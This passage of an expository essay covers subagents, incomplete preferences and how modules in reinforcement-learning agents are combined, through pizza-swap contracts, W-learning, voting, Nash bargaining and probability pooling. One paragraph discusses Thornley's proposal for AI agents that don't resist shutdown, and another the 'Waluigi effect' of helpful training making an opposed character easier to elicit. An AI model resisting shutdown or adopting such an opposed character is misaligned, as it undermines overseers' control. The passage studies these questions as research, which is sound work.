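| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

From time to time someone offers to replace their pizza with another, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. They will always give up cheese for another topping, and always accept sausage. The other swaps are less simple:

| Swap | David's change | John's change | Result |
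|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom to pepperoni | +1 | +1 | Both accept |
| Mushroom to anchovy | +2 | −1 | John vetoes |
| Anchovy to mushroom | −2 | +1 | David vetoes |
| Anchovy to pepperoni | −1 | +2 | David vetoes |
| Pepperoni to anchovy | +1 | −2 | John vetoes |

No single utility function fits these choices. The pair won't swap mushroom and anchovy in either direction, so those toppings would need equal utilities. The same is true of anchovy and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have equal utilities too, but both people prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

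The vetoes also prevent a change that both John and David want. If John let mushroom become anchovy, and David let anchovy become pepperoni, the overall effect would be to turn mushroom into pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell therefore propose that John and David sign a contract, before any offers arrive, to waive these two vetoes with certain probabilities. A random draw at the signing decides which waivers apply.

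Suppose John and David start with cheese and receive three offers, each equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy or sausage. There are 64 equally likely sequences of offers. The number that end with each topping, on average, is:

| Arrangement | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 4 | 14 | 9 | 37 |
| Only John waives his | 1 | 13 | 13 | 37 |
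| Both waive theirs | 1 | 19 | 7 | 37 |
| John waives his; David waives his with probability 2/3 | 1 | 17 | 9 | 37 |

In the last row, anchovy is as common as it was with both vetoes, while three of the 64 sequences now end with pepperoni instead of mushroom. Each person's expected utility rises from 207/64 to 210/64 (about 3.23 to 3.28).

With these utilities, David would also gain slightly if both people waived their vetoes. But if he valued anchovy at 3.9 instead of 3, the lost anchovy would outweigh his gain. The randomised contract would still benefit him because it leaves the amount of anchovy unchanged, and it works however strong the two people's preferences are.

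A single utility function, twice David's utility plus John's, now describes the pair. It assigns 4 to mushroom, 7 to both pepperoni and anchovy, and 12 to sausage. David's draw only determines how the pair breaks the tie between pepperoni and anchovy.

The general argument needs three options, A, B and C, where the committee prefers B to A but ranks neither against C. One waiver lets A become C, which makes C more likely, and the other lets C become B, which makes C less likely. If the two waivers apply with suitable probabilities, C stays as likely as before, and the only overall change is that B becomes more likely and A less likely. If no such trio exists, the options fall into groups. The committee ranks nothing within a group but ranks everything in one group above everything in the next, so numbering the groups in order gives a utility function.

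If a committee keeps signing contracts of this kind, it stops only when it acts like a single utility maximiser. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that groups of utility maximisers have an incentive to become a single maximiser, unless their negotiations break down. They present this as an intuitive argument, not a full proof. The group's final utility function depends on how its members bargain.

### What the contract assumes

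John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they swap pizzas, which Wentworth and Lorell call inconsistent myopia. This makes sense if a designer, or evolution, sets the preferences of an agent that looks only one step ahead, but less sense if the members make their own decisions. If they looked ahead when swapping too, they might accept a mushroom pizza because vegetarians nearby would trade sausage for it. Each pizza's value would then depend on later offers, and the contract would have to be a policy that changed with time and information.

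The contract also assumes that John and David agree about which offers to expect. Each time a waiver applies, the one who gave it loses 1 and the other gains 2. Counting only these immediate effects, they can tolerate a fair amount of disagreement. Suppose each estimates how many anchovy-to-pepperoni swaps there will be for every mushroom-to-anchovy swap. Some choice of waiver probabilities suits both unless David's estimate is at least four times John's. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might make the deal work if their beliefs differ too much.

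Enforcement is a more serious problem. John would do better to break his promise when the pair have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and so would David when they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. If nothing holds them to the contract, they face a prisoner's dilemma. People can sometimes rely on courts, but parts of a mind would need a substitute, such as the expectation in Ainslie's theory that one lapse will end cooperation for good. A designer who rewrites the members' preferences avoids the problem by removing the vetoes.

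Markets offer some evidence about how often such contracts succeed. Wentworth and Lorell note that most economists deny that a single utility maximiser could represent most real markets. If the argument is right, someone could arrange the missing contracts and take a share of the gains. Nobody has completed real markets this way, which suggests the contracts are hard to write or enforce, though it doesn't refute the argument for a small committee.

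### Avoiding losses by planning

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley had already challenged the idea that agents must have a utility function to avoid dominated strategies, which are worse by the agent's own preferences than some other available strategy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows what follows from their axioms, but not that an agent will satisfy them. Thornley points out that a money-pump argument for an axiom needs further assumptions, which may be false.

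Suppose an agent with John and David's combined preferences has a pepperoni pizza. It might swap pepperoni for anchovy and then anchovy for mushroom, since it has no preference against either swap, and end up with a pizza it likes less than the one it started with. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose something worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up pepperoni, the agent would therefore refuse mushroom. This policy never requires it to act against a preference, because it had no preference between anchovy and mushroom.

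Now suppose the agent starts with mushroom and knows it can swap it for anchovy, then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. An agent that always keeps what it has refuses the anchovy and misses the pepperoni. Thornley's rule is to reject any sequence of swaps if another available sequence gives a result at least as good by every utility in the set and better by at least one. Pepperoni is better than mushroom by both utilities, so the agent takes the anchovy and may then keep it or swap it for pepperoni. The agent needs no contract and still doesn't rank anchovy against pepperoni.

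An agent usually can't be sure which offers are coming, but the rule also works with probabilities. If the chance of a pepperoni offer is *r*, the plan to take anchovy and then pepperoni if possible is worth 3 − *r* to David and 1 + 2*r* to John. Keeping mushroom is worth 1 to David and 2 to John. The plan is better for both if *r* is above one half, so the agent must not keep mushroom in that case. Below one half, John would do worse under the plan, so keeping mushroom is not dominated.

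Thornley argues against Wentworth and Lorell that an agent that foresees a missed gain can plan to avoid the loss without completing its preferences, and that an agent that doesn't foresee the gain has no reason to change its preferences. The contract argument still holds mainly where a far-sighted designer shapes a short-sighted agent.

A designer who fixes an agent's preference in advance needs to know which opportunities are more likely. Suppose that half the time, anyone who picks anchovy over mushroom later gets the chance of a better mushroom pizza, and the other half of the time, anyone who picks mushroom later gets the chance of a better anchovy pizza. An agent that picks mushroom with probability *p* misses an improved version of its own pizza with probability 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is always one half, so fixing its preference in advance doesn't reduce the risk.

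### Does planning complete the preferences?

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) turned this kind of reply into theorems. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Under the proposed rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers the plans that are still acceptable at each point and chooses any of them that no other such plan previously beat. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never carries out a dominated plan, even when it can only assign probabilities to what will happen. If the agent reasons backwards from its last choices, this holds even when the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

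An agent might avoid losses only by coming to behave as though its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling, and argues against it with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away. Once the mule sets off towards the water, an observer can predict where it will end up. But the mule could equally well have chosen the hay, and it never came to prefer water.

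In the discussion of Petersen's post, Wentworth objected that the agent chooses a plan at the start and from then on acts as though it had complete preferences that favour that plan. On his view, the trammelling still happens, but all at once. Petersen answered that one choice doesn't reveal a stable preference, because the agent might choose differently if it faced the same options again.

Wentworth's objection is right about any single problem that the agent foresees in full, if the agent can randomise among plans. The set of expected-utility pairs available to John and David then has no dents like the one that prevented weighted sums from selecting a compromise. Every Pareto-optimal plan therefore maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, as the pizza contract does. Petersen is right that an agent need not use the same weights in a later problem that it didn't foresee.

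However, changing the weights can leave an animal worse off. Suppose an animal must choose either two meals or one drink today, and unexpectedly has to choose either one meal or two drinks tomorrow. Without fixed weights, it might take the drink today and the meal tomorrow, when it could have had two meals and two drinks. An animal that maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights never does this, because it takes today's drink only if a drink is worth at least two meals, and tomorrow's meal only if a meal is worth at least two drinks. Petersen's rule permits the mistake, because it compares an option only with those the animal knew about while it could still choose them. Fixed weights prevent it even when the animal can't foresee tomorrow's choice.

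Petersen proves a limit on trammelling for an agent that discovers new options as it goes. The result applies when the options divide into classes, such as kinds of hay and kinds of water, and the agent ranks everything within a class but nothing across classes. However many choices it has made, the agent can then still choose among at least as many options as there are classes. This covers the mule but not the pizza example. Mushroom and anchovy both rank below sausage, so all three would have to be in the same class, but mushroom and anchovy have no joint ranking against each other.

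The dispute matters to Thornley's proposal for artificial agents that don't resist shutdown, because the proposal relies on their having no preference between being shut down earlier and later. More recently, in 2025, Thornley answered that an agent can avoid money pumps by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past plans affect present choices, but Thornley replies that a designer only needs to know that an agent can let past plans affect its choices. He has also acknowledged, as a weakness in the proposal, that an agent with incomplete preferences may have no reason either to complete them or to keep them incomplete.

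### A veto without a committee

Incomplete preferences don't imply that an agent has subagents. The committee in *Why Subagents?* describes an agent's choices, and more than one committee can fit the same choices. An agent might prefer pepperoni to mushroom and rank neither against anchovy. A complete ranking consistent with that preference could put anchovy first, tied with pepperoni, between the two, tied with mushroom, or last. The representation Petersen uses includes all five rankings as committee members. Wentworth replied that two are enough, and the rankings with anchovy first and last do produce the same vetoes as all five. An observer can't tell from the choices alone whether there are five members, two, or one planner that checks two scores before it moves.

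The members of a committee can want the same things and differ only in their beliefs. Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, measure incompleteness of beliefs separately from incompleteness of tastes. An animal that wants only water may be unable to rank two lakes because it has no settled opinion about which is more likely to be dry. A committee could represent this animal too, with members who all want water but disagree about which lake is more likely to be dry.

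Thornley's work with simple reinforcement learners is a more direct counterexample. He and his colleagues reduced the reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length and kept the learners from remembering their earlier choices. The learners came to choose at random between longer and shorter runs. Thornley defines a lack of preference as choosing at random, so by his definition each learner has incomplete preferences, even though it has one reward and no subsystem with a veto.

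Petersen says the theorems don't rely on subagents. A commenter replied that the incentive to make a contract doesn't rely on them either. An agent without separate parts could notice that its preferences contain several complete rankings and trade one ranking against another for its own benefit.

Real subagents would still affect whether the agent could carry out its plan. Suppose it takes anchovy to get pepperoni later. A single planner that doesn't rank the two can switch when pepperoni becomes available. If David is a real subsystem and still has his veto, he will block the switch, and the agent will be left with anchovy unless something holds him to the agreement.

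## Subsystems that vote, bargain or pool their judgements

Giving every subsystem a veto protects each from the others, but it can leave the agent unable to act. Other rules allow a subsystem to be overruled. They differ in what each subsystem must report, which may be a value for every action, a single favourite, a ranking, or a probability for every outcome. A rule that uses more information can find better compromises, but it depends more on the reports being accurate and on the same scale.

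### Adding up action values

The simplest rule is to add up the subagents' values for each action. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) give each subagent its own reward and its own learning process. Each subagent sends an arbitrator its action value, or Q-value, for each action, and the arbitrator picks the action with the highest total. The arbitrator can therefore pick an action that no subagent ranks highest, which it could not do if each subagent reported only its top action. For example, if walking north is worth 1 to Hunger and 0 to Thirst, walking south is worth the reverse, and going to a riverbank with a few berries is worth 0.8 to each, the animal goes to the riverbank because its total is 1.6 and the other two options total 1 each.

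Adding the modules' scores goes wrong when each module's scores are calculated as if it will control the body from the next step onwards. Suppose an animal stands between food and water, and reaching either one ends the task. Food gives Hunger a reward of 1, water gives Thirst a reward of 1, and each step of waiting multiplies a reward by 0.9. Going to the food scores 1 + 0 = 1, and so does going to the water. Waiting scores 0.9 for Hunger, on the assumption that the animal will go to the food next, and 0.9 for Thirst, on the assumption that it will go to the water. The total is 1.8, so the animal waits. The scores are the same at each later step, so it never moves.

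*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) calls a state an attractor if the agent stays there instead of pursuing either reward. With rewards r₁ and r₂ and discount factor γ, this happens whenever γ(r₁ + r₂) is larger than both r₁ and r₂. If the rewards are equal, any discount factor above 0.5 is enough. The agent resembles Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't choose between food and drink, but a coin toss wouldn't help the agent because waiting has the highest total value. That total is wrong because each module calculates its value from its own best future before the arbitrator adds the values up, and the two futures can't both happen.

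An agent caught in an attractor can also keep acting without making progress. In another example from Laroche and colleagues, an agent has a wall to the south and a fruit two steps away in each of the other three directions. Stepping towards one fruit takes it further from the other two. With γ at 0.9, stepping north scores 0.9 + 2 × 0.729 = 2.36. Bumping into the wall leaves all three fruits two steps away and scores 3 × 0.81 = 2.43, so the agent walks into the wall for ever.

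Russell and Zimdars fix this by using Sarsa, so that each module learns the value of what the agent will actually do. Q-learning and Sarsa are both forms of temporal-difference learning, but Q-learning's target assumes the module's best next action, while Sarsa's uses the next action the agent takes. In the waiting example, the animal keeps waiting at first, so if each update replaces the old estimate completely, the total value of waiting falls from 1.8 to 1.62, then 1.46, 1.31, 1.18, 1.06 and 0.96. Once the total is below 1, the animal moves, for example to the food. After that, waiting for one step is worth 0.9 to Hunger and nothing to Thirst, so going at once is better.

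Russell and Zimdars report that if every subagent uses Sarsa, the whole agent learns the best policy for the summed reward, but if they use Q-learning it may not. Laroche and colleagues give a short proof for modules that predict the arbitrator's choices. These modules all assume the same next action, so the sum of their values satisfies the equation that defines the best values for a single learner with the summed reward. The repaired subsystems therefore behave exactly like one planner that weighs several objectives.

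The proof requires every module to observe everything that affects the joint choice. A Hunger module that observes only food can't predict when the body will turn aside to drink. But much of the appeal of separate modules is that each can ignore most of the world, and meeting the proof's requirement reduces that advantage.

Laroche and colleagues tested the designs in a simplified version of Pac-Man, with two ghosts and a separate module for each of 75 places where fruit might be. With γ at 0.9, modules that each assumed they would control future actions sent the player to the middle of the maze, where it stood still until a ghost approached. Lowering γ to 0.4 fixed this and gave nearly optimal play. So did keeping γ at 0.9 and having the modules predict the joint choice, although each had information about only part of the game and the proof didn't apply. With the lower γ, distant fruit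 contributed so little value that random noise in the rewards hid it. The predicting modules did better even with 100 times as much noise variance. A third design assumed that future actions would be random. It has no attractors, but it makes an agent too cautious. For example, the agent will not cross a bridge, because it assumes it would move at random and might fall off.

### Letting the module with most to lose act

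Modules can also compete for control. In *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning* (Humphrys, 1996), each module proposes its favourite action with a strength, W, and the body carries out the proposal with the highest W. When a module loses, it compares the value it expected from its own proposal with its actual reward at that step plus the discounted value of the best action open to it afterwards. It then moves its W towards the difference, so the module that ends up in control is roughly the one that would lose the most value if another module's action were chosen.

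Humphrys shows why W-learning might be better than obeying the module with the highest value. Suppose one module values two actions at 1.1 and 1, and another values them at 0 and 0.9. Obeying the module with the highest value means taking the first action, which gives the two modules a total of 1.1. But the first module would lose only 0.1 if the second action were taken, while the second module would lose 0.9 if the first were taken. W-learning therefore selects the second action, for a total of 1.9.

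The leader doesn't update its own W. A module loses nothing when its own action is carried out, so an update would pull the leader's W towards zero until a rival overtook it, and control would never settle on one module.

W-learning also avoids the waiting trap, even though each losing module calculates its loss as if it will regain control at the next step. Neither Hunger nor Thirst rates waiting highest, so neither proposes it. For the same reason, W-learning would never send the animal to the riverbank with the berries. Assuming that control returns at the next step makes a module underestimate its loss when it is about to lose several times in a row.

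Humphrys tested these rules on a simulated house robot that had to vacuum, watch strangers, put out fires and recharge itself. He gave each method a score per 100 steps:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| One learner with a single reward | 6.285 |
| Hand-written strict order of priorities | 8.612 |
| Switch that learns which module to obey | 13.641 |
| W-learning | 13.446 |
| Highest action value wins | 15.313 |

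W-learning nearly matched the learned switch with 1,600 stored values instead of 9.6 million, but the cruder rule beat both. Humphrys attributes this to the house containing few conflicts like the one in his example. Most of the robot's actions were movements, and two directions that suited one module almost equally well were usually close together and suited the other modules almost equally too.

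The scores are weaker evidence for competition among modules than they seem. For the last two methods, Humphrys set the size of each module's rewards using a genetic algorithm, a type of evolutionary search, guided by the overall score. The overall objective therefore determined how strong each module was, even though the modules weren't given that objective. The single learner had no such help. It also had to use neural networks to cover 1.2 million states, while each module could use a small table.

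W-learning only approximates the rule of obeying the module with the most to lose. Humphrys explains in *Minimize the Worst Unhappiness (revisited)*, a chapter of his thesis, that when modules have different actions, a module can learn how much it loses under another's control only while the other is in control, and it is impractical to try this for every pair. Control passes from one module to the next until no module has lost enough to take over, and the final leader can depend on which module led first.

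Competition suits agents whose objectives are added or removed over time. Shabadi and Mallik (2026), in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, give each objective a selfish policy that bids for the right to act and bids higher when its situation is more urgent. Each policy joins or leaves the auction with its objective.

### Voting inside an agent

Sums and bids both require a common scale. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, tested an agent without one. The agent is a rabbit on a grid of 25 squares, with one module for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. They multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, as might happen if a different programmer had written it. The module's preferences stayed the same, but it now dominated the sum, and the rabbit settled at a lower score.

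A vote by ranking needs no common scale. Unfortunately, the economist Kenneth Arrow had proved that no method of combining rankings has all the properties one would want. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006) applied his theorem to a single agent, treating its modules as the voters and its actions as the candidates. As Simpkins and Isbell summarise the argument, a rule for choosing actions should have five properties:

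- Universality: it can handle any set of modules.
- Unanimity: if every module prefers one action, the agent takes it.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: whether the agent favours A or B doesn't depend on whether C is available.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one module's values by a constant changes nothing.
- Non-dictatorship: no module always gets its way.

With three or more actions, no rule has all of these properties. Adding up values violates scale invariance. Majority voting between pairs of actions can produce a cycle, as it did with Jackson and Yariv's three streams of consumption, and then it selects no action.

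A points system avoids cycles but violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the animal can go north, go south, rest or dig, and each module gives 3 points to its first choice, then 2, 1 and 0 to the others. Hunger and a third module, Warmth, rank north first and south second. Thirst ranks south first and north second. North gets 8 points and south 7, so the animal goes north. But if Thirst misreports its ranking by putting north last, below resting and digging, north falls to 6 points and the animal goes south.

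Bhat and colleagues proposed giving up non-dictatorship by adding a "benevolent dictator", a special module that decides which module to obey. Simpkins and Isbell built such an arbitrator, which learns from its own reward: 1 for eating, 0.5 for each step survived without eating, and 0 for meeting the wolf. It performed as well as the sum did with matched scales, and rescaling the wolf module's rewards did not hurt its performance. But someone had to decide that a step of survival is worth half a meal, so the trade-off that the modules couldn't settle is now built into the arbitrator's single objective.

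How much the theorem matters depends on where the modules came from. In a society, people dispute whether one citizen's gains can be compared with another's. Inside an animal, the same selection process may have built both Hunger and Thirst and matched their scales, much as Humphrys's genetic algorithm did, in which case adding their values makes sense. Scale invariance matters most when a programmer combines modules that other people wrote. Misreporting also requires an incentive, and a module that Sarsa trains to predict its own reward has none, because the training corrects its errors whether or not they helped it win.

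### The Nash bargain

Multiplication offers a way round the problem of scale. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that two bargainers should choose the option that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are their expected utilities from the option and d₁ and d₂ are what they get if they fail to agree. If Hunger starts to measure its utility in units a tenth of the size, every product becomes ten times as large and their order stays the same.

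Nash showed that choosing the option with the highest product of the bargainers' gains is the only rule that meets four conditions. The choice must be Pareto-optimal, must treat the bargainers alike when their positions are alike, must not depend on the units or zero points of their utilities, and must stay the same if some of the rejected options disappear. The proof begins by rescaling both utilities so that the option with the highest product gives each bargainer a gain of 1. No available option can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because the bargainers could mix it in with a small probability and raise the product above 1. If every pair of gains adding up to 2 or less were available, the bargainers' positions would be alike, so the first two conditions would select a gain of 1 for each. By the fourth condition, removing the pairs that aren't actually available doesn't change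 this choice.

The product violates the independence axiom of expected utility, which is a different condition from the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Take three options with these gains:

| Option | Hunger | Thirst | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Coin toss between B and C | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

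The pair prefers A to B, so independence requires it to prefer the toss that includes A. But it prefers the toss that includes B, because B makes up for C giving Thirst nothing. No utility function has expected values that rank the options this way.

In any one problem, though, the proof shows that the option with the highest product of gains also has the highest weighted sum of gains, where each bargainer's weight is one divided by their gain from that option. These weights change from problem to problem, so no fixed weighted sum can match the product in all of them.

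Nash's rule avoids Arrow's theorem by giving up universality. It applies only to options that leave both bargainers better off than they would be without a deal. Outside that range, it can rank an option higher even though it is worse for both. An option that leaves each bargainer 2 units worse off has a product of 4, so it ranks above one that leaves each only 1 unit worse off, which has a product of 1.

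The outcome also depends on what happens without a deal. If Hunger and Thirst divide 10 units and get nothing unless they agree, each receives 5. If Hunger could get 4 by itself, it receives 7 and Thirst 3. Subsystems that share a body can't walk away from a negotiation as two firms can, so anyone who applies the rule to a mind has to specify what the body does when they fail to agree.

### Pooling probabilities

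The rules so far combine values but not beliefs. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) model an agent as a single probability distribution over outcomes, which represents both its beliefs and its values. They base this on the view from active inference (the part of Friston's theory that deals with action) that an agent predicts the outcomes it tries to bring about. The welfare that agent *i* gets from outcome *o* is log Pᵢ(o), the logarithm of the probability the agent assigns to that outcome.

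To form a composite agent, they add up the members' welfare with weights βᵢ that sum to one and turn the result back into probabilities:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This is logarithmic pooling. With equal weights and two members, it takes the square root of the product of their probabilities. A member benefits from joining if its expected welfare is at least as high under the composite's distribution as under its own, that is, if

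Δᵢ = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ]

is not negative.

Suppose the possible outcomes are a meal alone, a drink alone, and both. Hunger gives them probabilities of 0.09, 0.01 and 0.90, and Thirst gives them 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. Multiplying the two probabilities for each outcome and taking the square root gives 0.03, 0.03 and 0.90. Dividing these by their sum, 0.96, gives the composite's probabilities, which are about 0.031, 0.031 and 0.938. Hunger's expected welfare rises from −0.358 to −0.318, and so does Thirst's. Hunger accepts a lower probability of a meal alone, and Thirst of a drink alone, in return for a higher probability of both, the outcome they both like best.

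Ordinary averaging would give 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, and both members' welfare would fall to −0.445. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never benefit one member without harming another. Their formula for the change in welfare is

Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P ‖ Pᵢ),

where H measures how spread out a distribution is and KL, which is never negative, measures how far P is from Pᵢ. An average is at least as spread out as its members are on average, so the weighted sum of the changes can't be positive. Lee and colleagues compare averaging to picking a dictator at random, which exposes each member to the risk that an opponent will win.

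With only two outcomes, logarithmic pooling also fails. Suppose the animal gets either food or water, and two members assign different probabilities to food. The pooled probability lies between theirs. A member gains only if pooling raises the probability of the outcome it thinks more likely. Pooling lowers the probability of food for the member with the higher estimate, so that member can gain only if its estimate is below one half. It raises the probability for the other member, which can gain only if its estimate is above one half. They can't both gain, because the higher estimate would then have to be below the lower one.

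Lee and colleagues prove that, with three or more outcomes, a group of any size can exist in which every member strictly gains. But some members are incompatible whatever the weights. Suppose Hunger gives the three outcomes probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and Thirst gives them 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. Each can gain only if the pool gives its favourite outcome a probability above 0.90, and every possible pool gives both favourites less than that.

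What benefits an agent also doesn't always benefit all of its parts. Lee and colleagues construct an agent that gains from joining a group while one of its subagents ends up worse off. Similarly, a job might help a person's career even though the part of them that wants sleep would have refused it.

Part of the benefit of joining arises because Lee and colleagues model a member on its own as sampling outcomes from its own distribution. In the first example, Hunger alone gets a meal without a drink 9% of the time, although it values having both more highly. If it always chose the outcome with the highest welfare, it would get both every time and score −0.105, better than it does in the group. Pooling therefore helps a member that samples but offers nothing to one that already maximises. Sampling is a reasonable model of a program that picks words at random according to their probabilities.

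The framework also can't reveal which parts an agent has. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution with no zero probabilities can be split into any number of different components that pool back into the original. They acknowledge that these components need not match any circuit or personality identifiable inside a network.

This matters for their main application, the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to be helpful seems to make the opposite character easier to bring out. If training gives more weight to a benevolent component but keeps the overall distribution close to the original, something has to offset the change. Lee and colleagues emphasise that an opposed component may gain weight, but their inequality also allows other benevolent components to lose weight instead.

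### One theory for parts and wholes

A pool of agents can itself join a larger pool, so the framework is an early attempt at a theory that applies at every level. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, has a similar aim, which he calls hierarchical agency. Game theory describes how agents deal with others at the same level, such as one firm with another. Kulveit wants an equally precise account of how a composite agent deals with the agents inside it, such as a firm with its employees.

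Richard Ngo, who co-wrote the pooling paper, calls his programme coalitional agency. His essay *Coalitional agency* assumes that an agent's goals behave like subagents that understand their situation and protect themselves. It also assumes that the agent has a higher-level goal of making its goals more systematic, which has to bargain with the others. Its third assumption is that outside incentives affect how strong each goal's position is and whether agreements will hold, but don't dictate the result. A goal that arrived early may therefore keep its influence after cleverer ones appear. Ngo gives his own childhood goals as an example.

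Ngo later explained why he wants one theory for all levels. Active inference treats the parts of an agent as cooperating, while separate agents may compete, and this makes one level special. Ngo thinks the biggest obstacle to a goal is often another goal in the same mind, so he wants game theory to apply inside agents too. He proposes that parts bargain over methods of making decisions, because they can't negotiate in advance over every situation that might arise. One such method is for one person to cut a cake and the other to choose first, and each does best by following it honestly. For a mind, he suggests prediction markets to settle beliefs, auctions to choose actions and votes to weigh values.

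One reader of *Coalitional agency* complained that it didn't explain what a goal is, and asked for a formal definition. Ngo had already called the idea "speculative and vague". He listed ways to make it precise, including replacing the independence axiom and deriving the idea from known solutions to bargaining problems. His paper with Lee and Kondor partly answers the complaint with definitions and theorems. But it treats members as fixed distributions with fixed weights, so it doesn't yet model the bargaining that the programme is about, including negotiation, broken promises and members' responses to one another.

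A deeper objection is that a competent coalition would turn into a single maximiser. Ngo argued that a weighted sum is too rigid for two agents who each value cake in proportion to its amount. Under Harsanyi's theorem, they would give all the cake to whichever has the larger weight, or not care who gets it if their weights are equal. A critic replied that such agents should welcome the rigid rule. Suppose that each day the pair can make either 10 cakes for one of them or 4 for the other, and each is equally likely to be the one who could get 10. Dividing the resources equally gives each an average of 3.5 cakes a day, while giving everything to the one who could get 10 gives each an average of 5. If the agents valued each extra cake less than the last, a weighted sum of their utilities would divide the cake anyway.

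Ngo accepted these points but replied that the deal fails under slightly less ideal conditions. Each agent has a motive to lie about costs. One that learns it will get no more cake has a motive to defect, and an outsider could offer cheap cake on condition that only one of them eats it. Standard theory treats these problems as messy details, but Ngo takes them as a sign that something is missing from the theory.

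Another critic argued more generally that merging agents should want a Pareto-optimal arrangement, and would therefore become a single maximiser. Like Wentworth's objection to Petersen, this is right about situations the agents can fully foresee. Ngo's case for bargaining over methods concerns situations they can't foresee. An agreement covering every situation would also have to be honest and enforceable, and Ngo doubts that real subsystems could reach one.

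Ngo's replies explain why a coalition might remain a coalition, but they don't show that its members do better than they would under a single maximiser with well-chosen weights. He has no theorem specifying when they would do better. He hypothesises that ideal bargaining over methods would often lead to something like his combination of markets, auctions and votes. A third critic doubted that the combination needs real parts, because a single agent could work out what a coalition would decide and then do it.

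## Why one purpose can be served by conflicting parts

To work out what a coalition would decide, a single agent needs enough computing power to do all the coalition's calculations itself. Brains and computer programs have limited computing power, which may explain why evolution, or training for one overall purpose, would produce parts that disagree. Conflict would otherwise seem wasteful, since an animal whose parts obstruct one another should lose out to one that decides smoothly.

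Livnat and Pippenger (2006) analysed this puzzle mathematically in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*. They found that the best possible decision-making system under physiological limits can contain conflicting "selfish" agents, even though the whole serves one purpose. Natural selection could therefore produce internal conflict while acting only on whole animals.

### How a limit can make selfish parts useful

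A simplified version of Minsky's hungry and thirsty animal, which is not Livnat and Pippenger's own model, illustrates how this can happen. Suppose the animal's shortfalls of food and water can each be 0, 1, 2 or 3, with all 16 combinations equally likely. The payoff to the whole animal equals its food shortfall if it eats and its water shortfall if it drinks. The animal does best by always serving the larger need, for an average payoff of 2.125.

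Under a limit on computation, one part receives only the food shortfall and can signal for a meal, while another receives only the water shortfall and can signal for a drink. A switch compares the two signals, and the animal acts on the stronger. In the best design, each signal is as strong as the shortfall behind it, and the animal reaches the full 2.125.

In this example, a part has a goal of its own if its demands fit an objective that differs from the whole animal's. The food part meets this test. If the animal is short of two units of food and three of water, the food part still demands a meal, although a drink would be better for the animal. Both parts demand control in nine of the 16 situations, and in six of those nine, one part demands the worse option.

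Suppose the food part's demand were weaker when the animal was short of two units of food, to allow for the possibility that it was very thirsty. The animal would gain nothing, because the switch already chooses water when thirst is greater. If the demand became weak enough, the animal would also drink when it was short of only one unit of water, and its average payoff would fall.

The limit makes the animal do worse once it has a third option. Suppose it can also go to a riverbank that provides a little of both food and water, worth 0.55 times the sum of the two shortfalls. When both shortfalls are three, the riverbank is worth 3.3, while a meal or a drink alone is worth 3. A planner that received both shortfalls would go there whenever they were equal and above zero, and its choices would be worth about 2.16 on average. The limited animal never goes there, because neither part can trigger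 that choice.

Livnat and Pippenger (2008), in *Systematic mistakes are likely in bounded optimal decision-making systems*, modelled networks with many components, much as a brain has many neurons. They proved that for almost all tasks, and for a wide range of limits on the network's complexity, even the best possible network makes systematic mistakes. This result is stronger than the one about conflict, which is only that an optimal system can contain conflicting agents. But systematic mistakes are not evidence of conflict, since a single planner with too little computing power would make them too.

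Without a limit, conflict has no advantage of this kind, because an unlimited planner can copy the decisions of any set of specialists and correct the bad ones. *selection processes for subagents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies similar reasoning to limits on time. It considers an organism that discovers a crucial fact about its surroundings only shortly before it must act. If different facts call for very different calculations, selection might favour a separate optimising part for each. With more time, the organism could perhaps use the same machinery for all the calculations, and if they were easy, it might not need optimising parts at all. The post suggests looking for such parts in a neural network trained on a game that reveals most of the relevant information late.

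Energy is limited too. *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2011) models a coordinator that divides scarce resources among brain systems with different tasks. Information about each system's needs is available only to that system, so the coordinator has to arbitrate between competing demands. The model assumes that the systems compete, so it explains how a brain might manage conflict better than it explains why the conflict exists.

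### Conflict as a by-product of robustness

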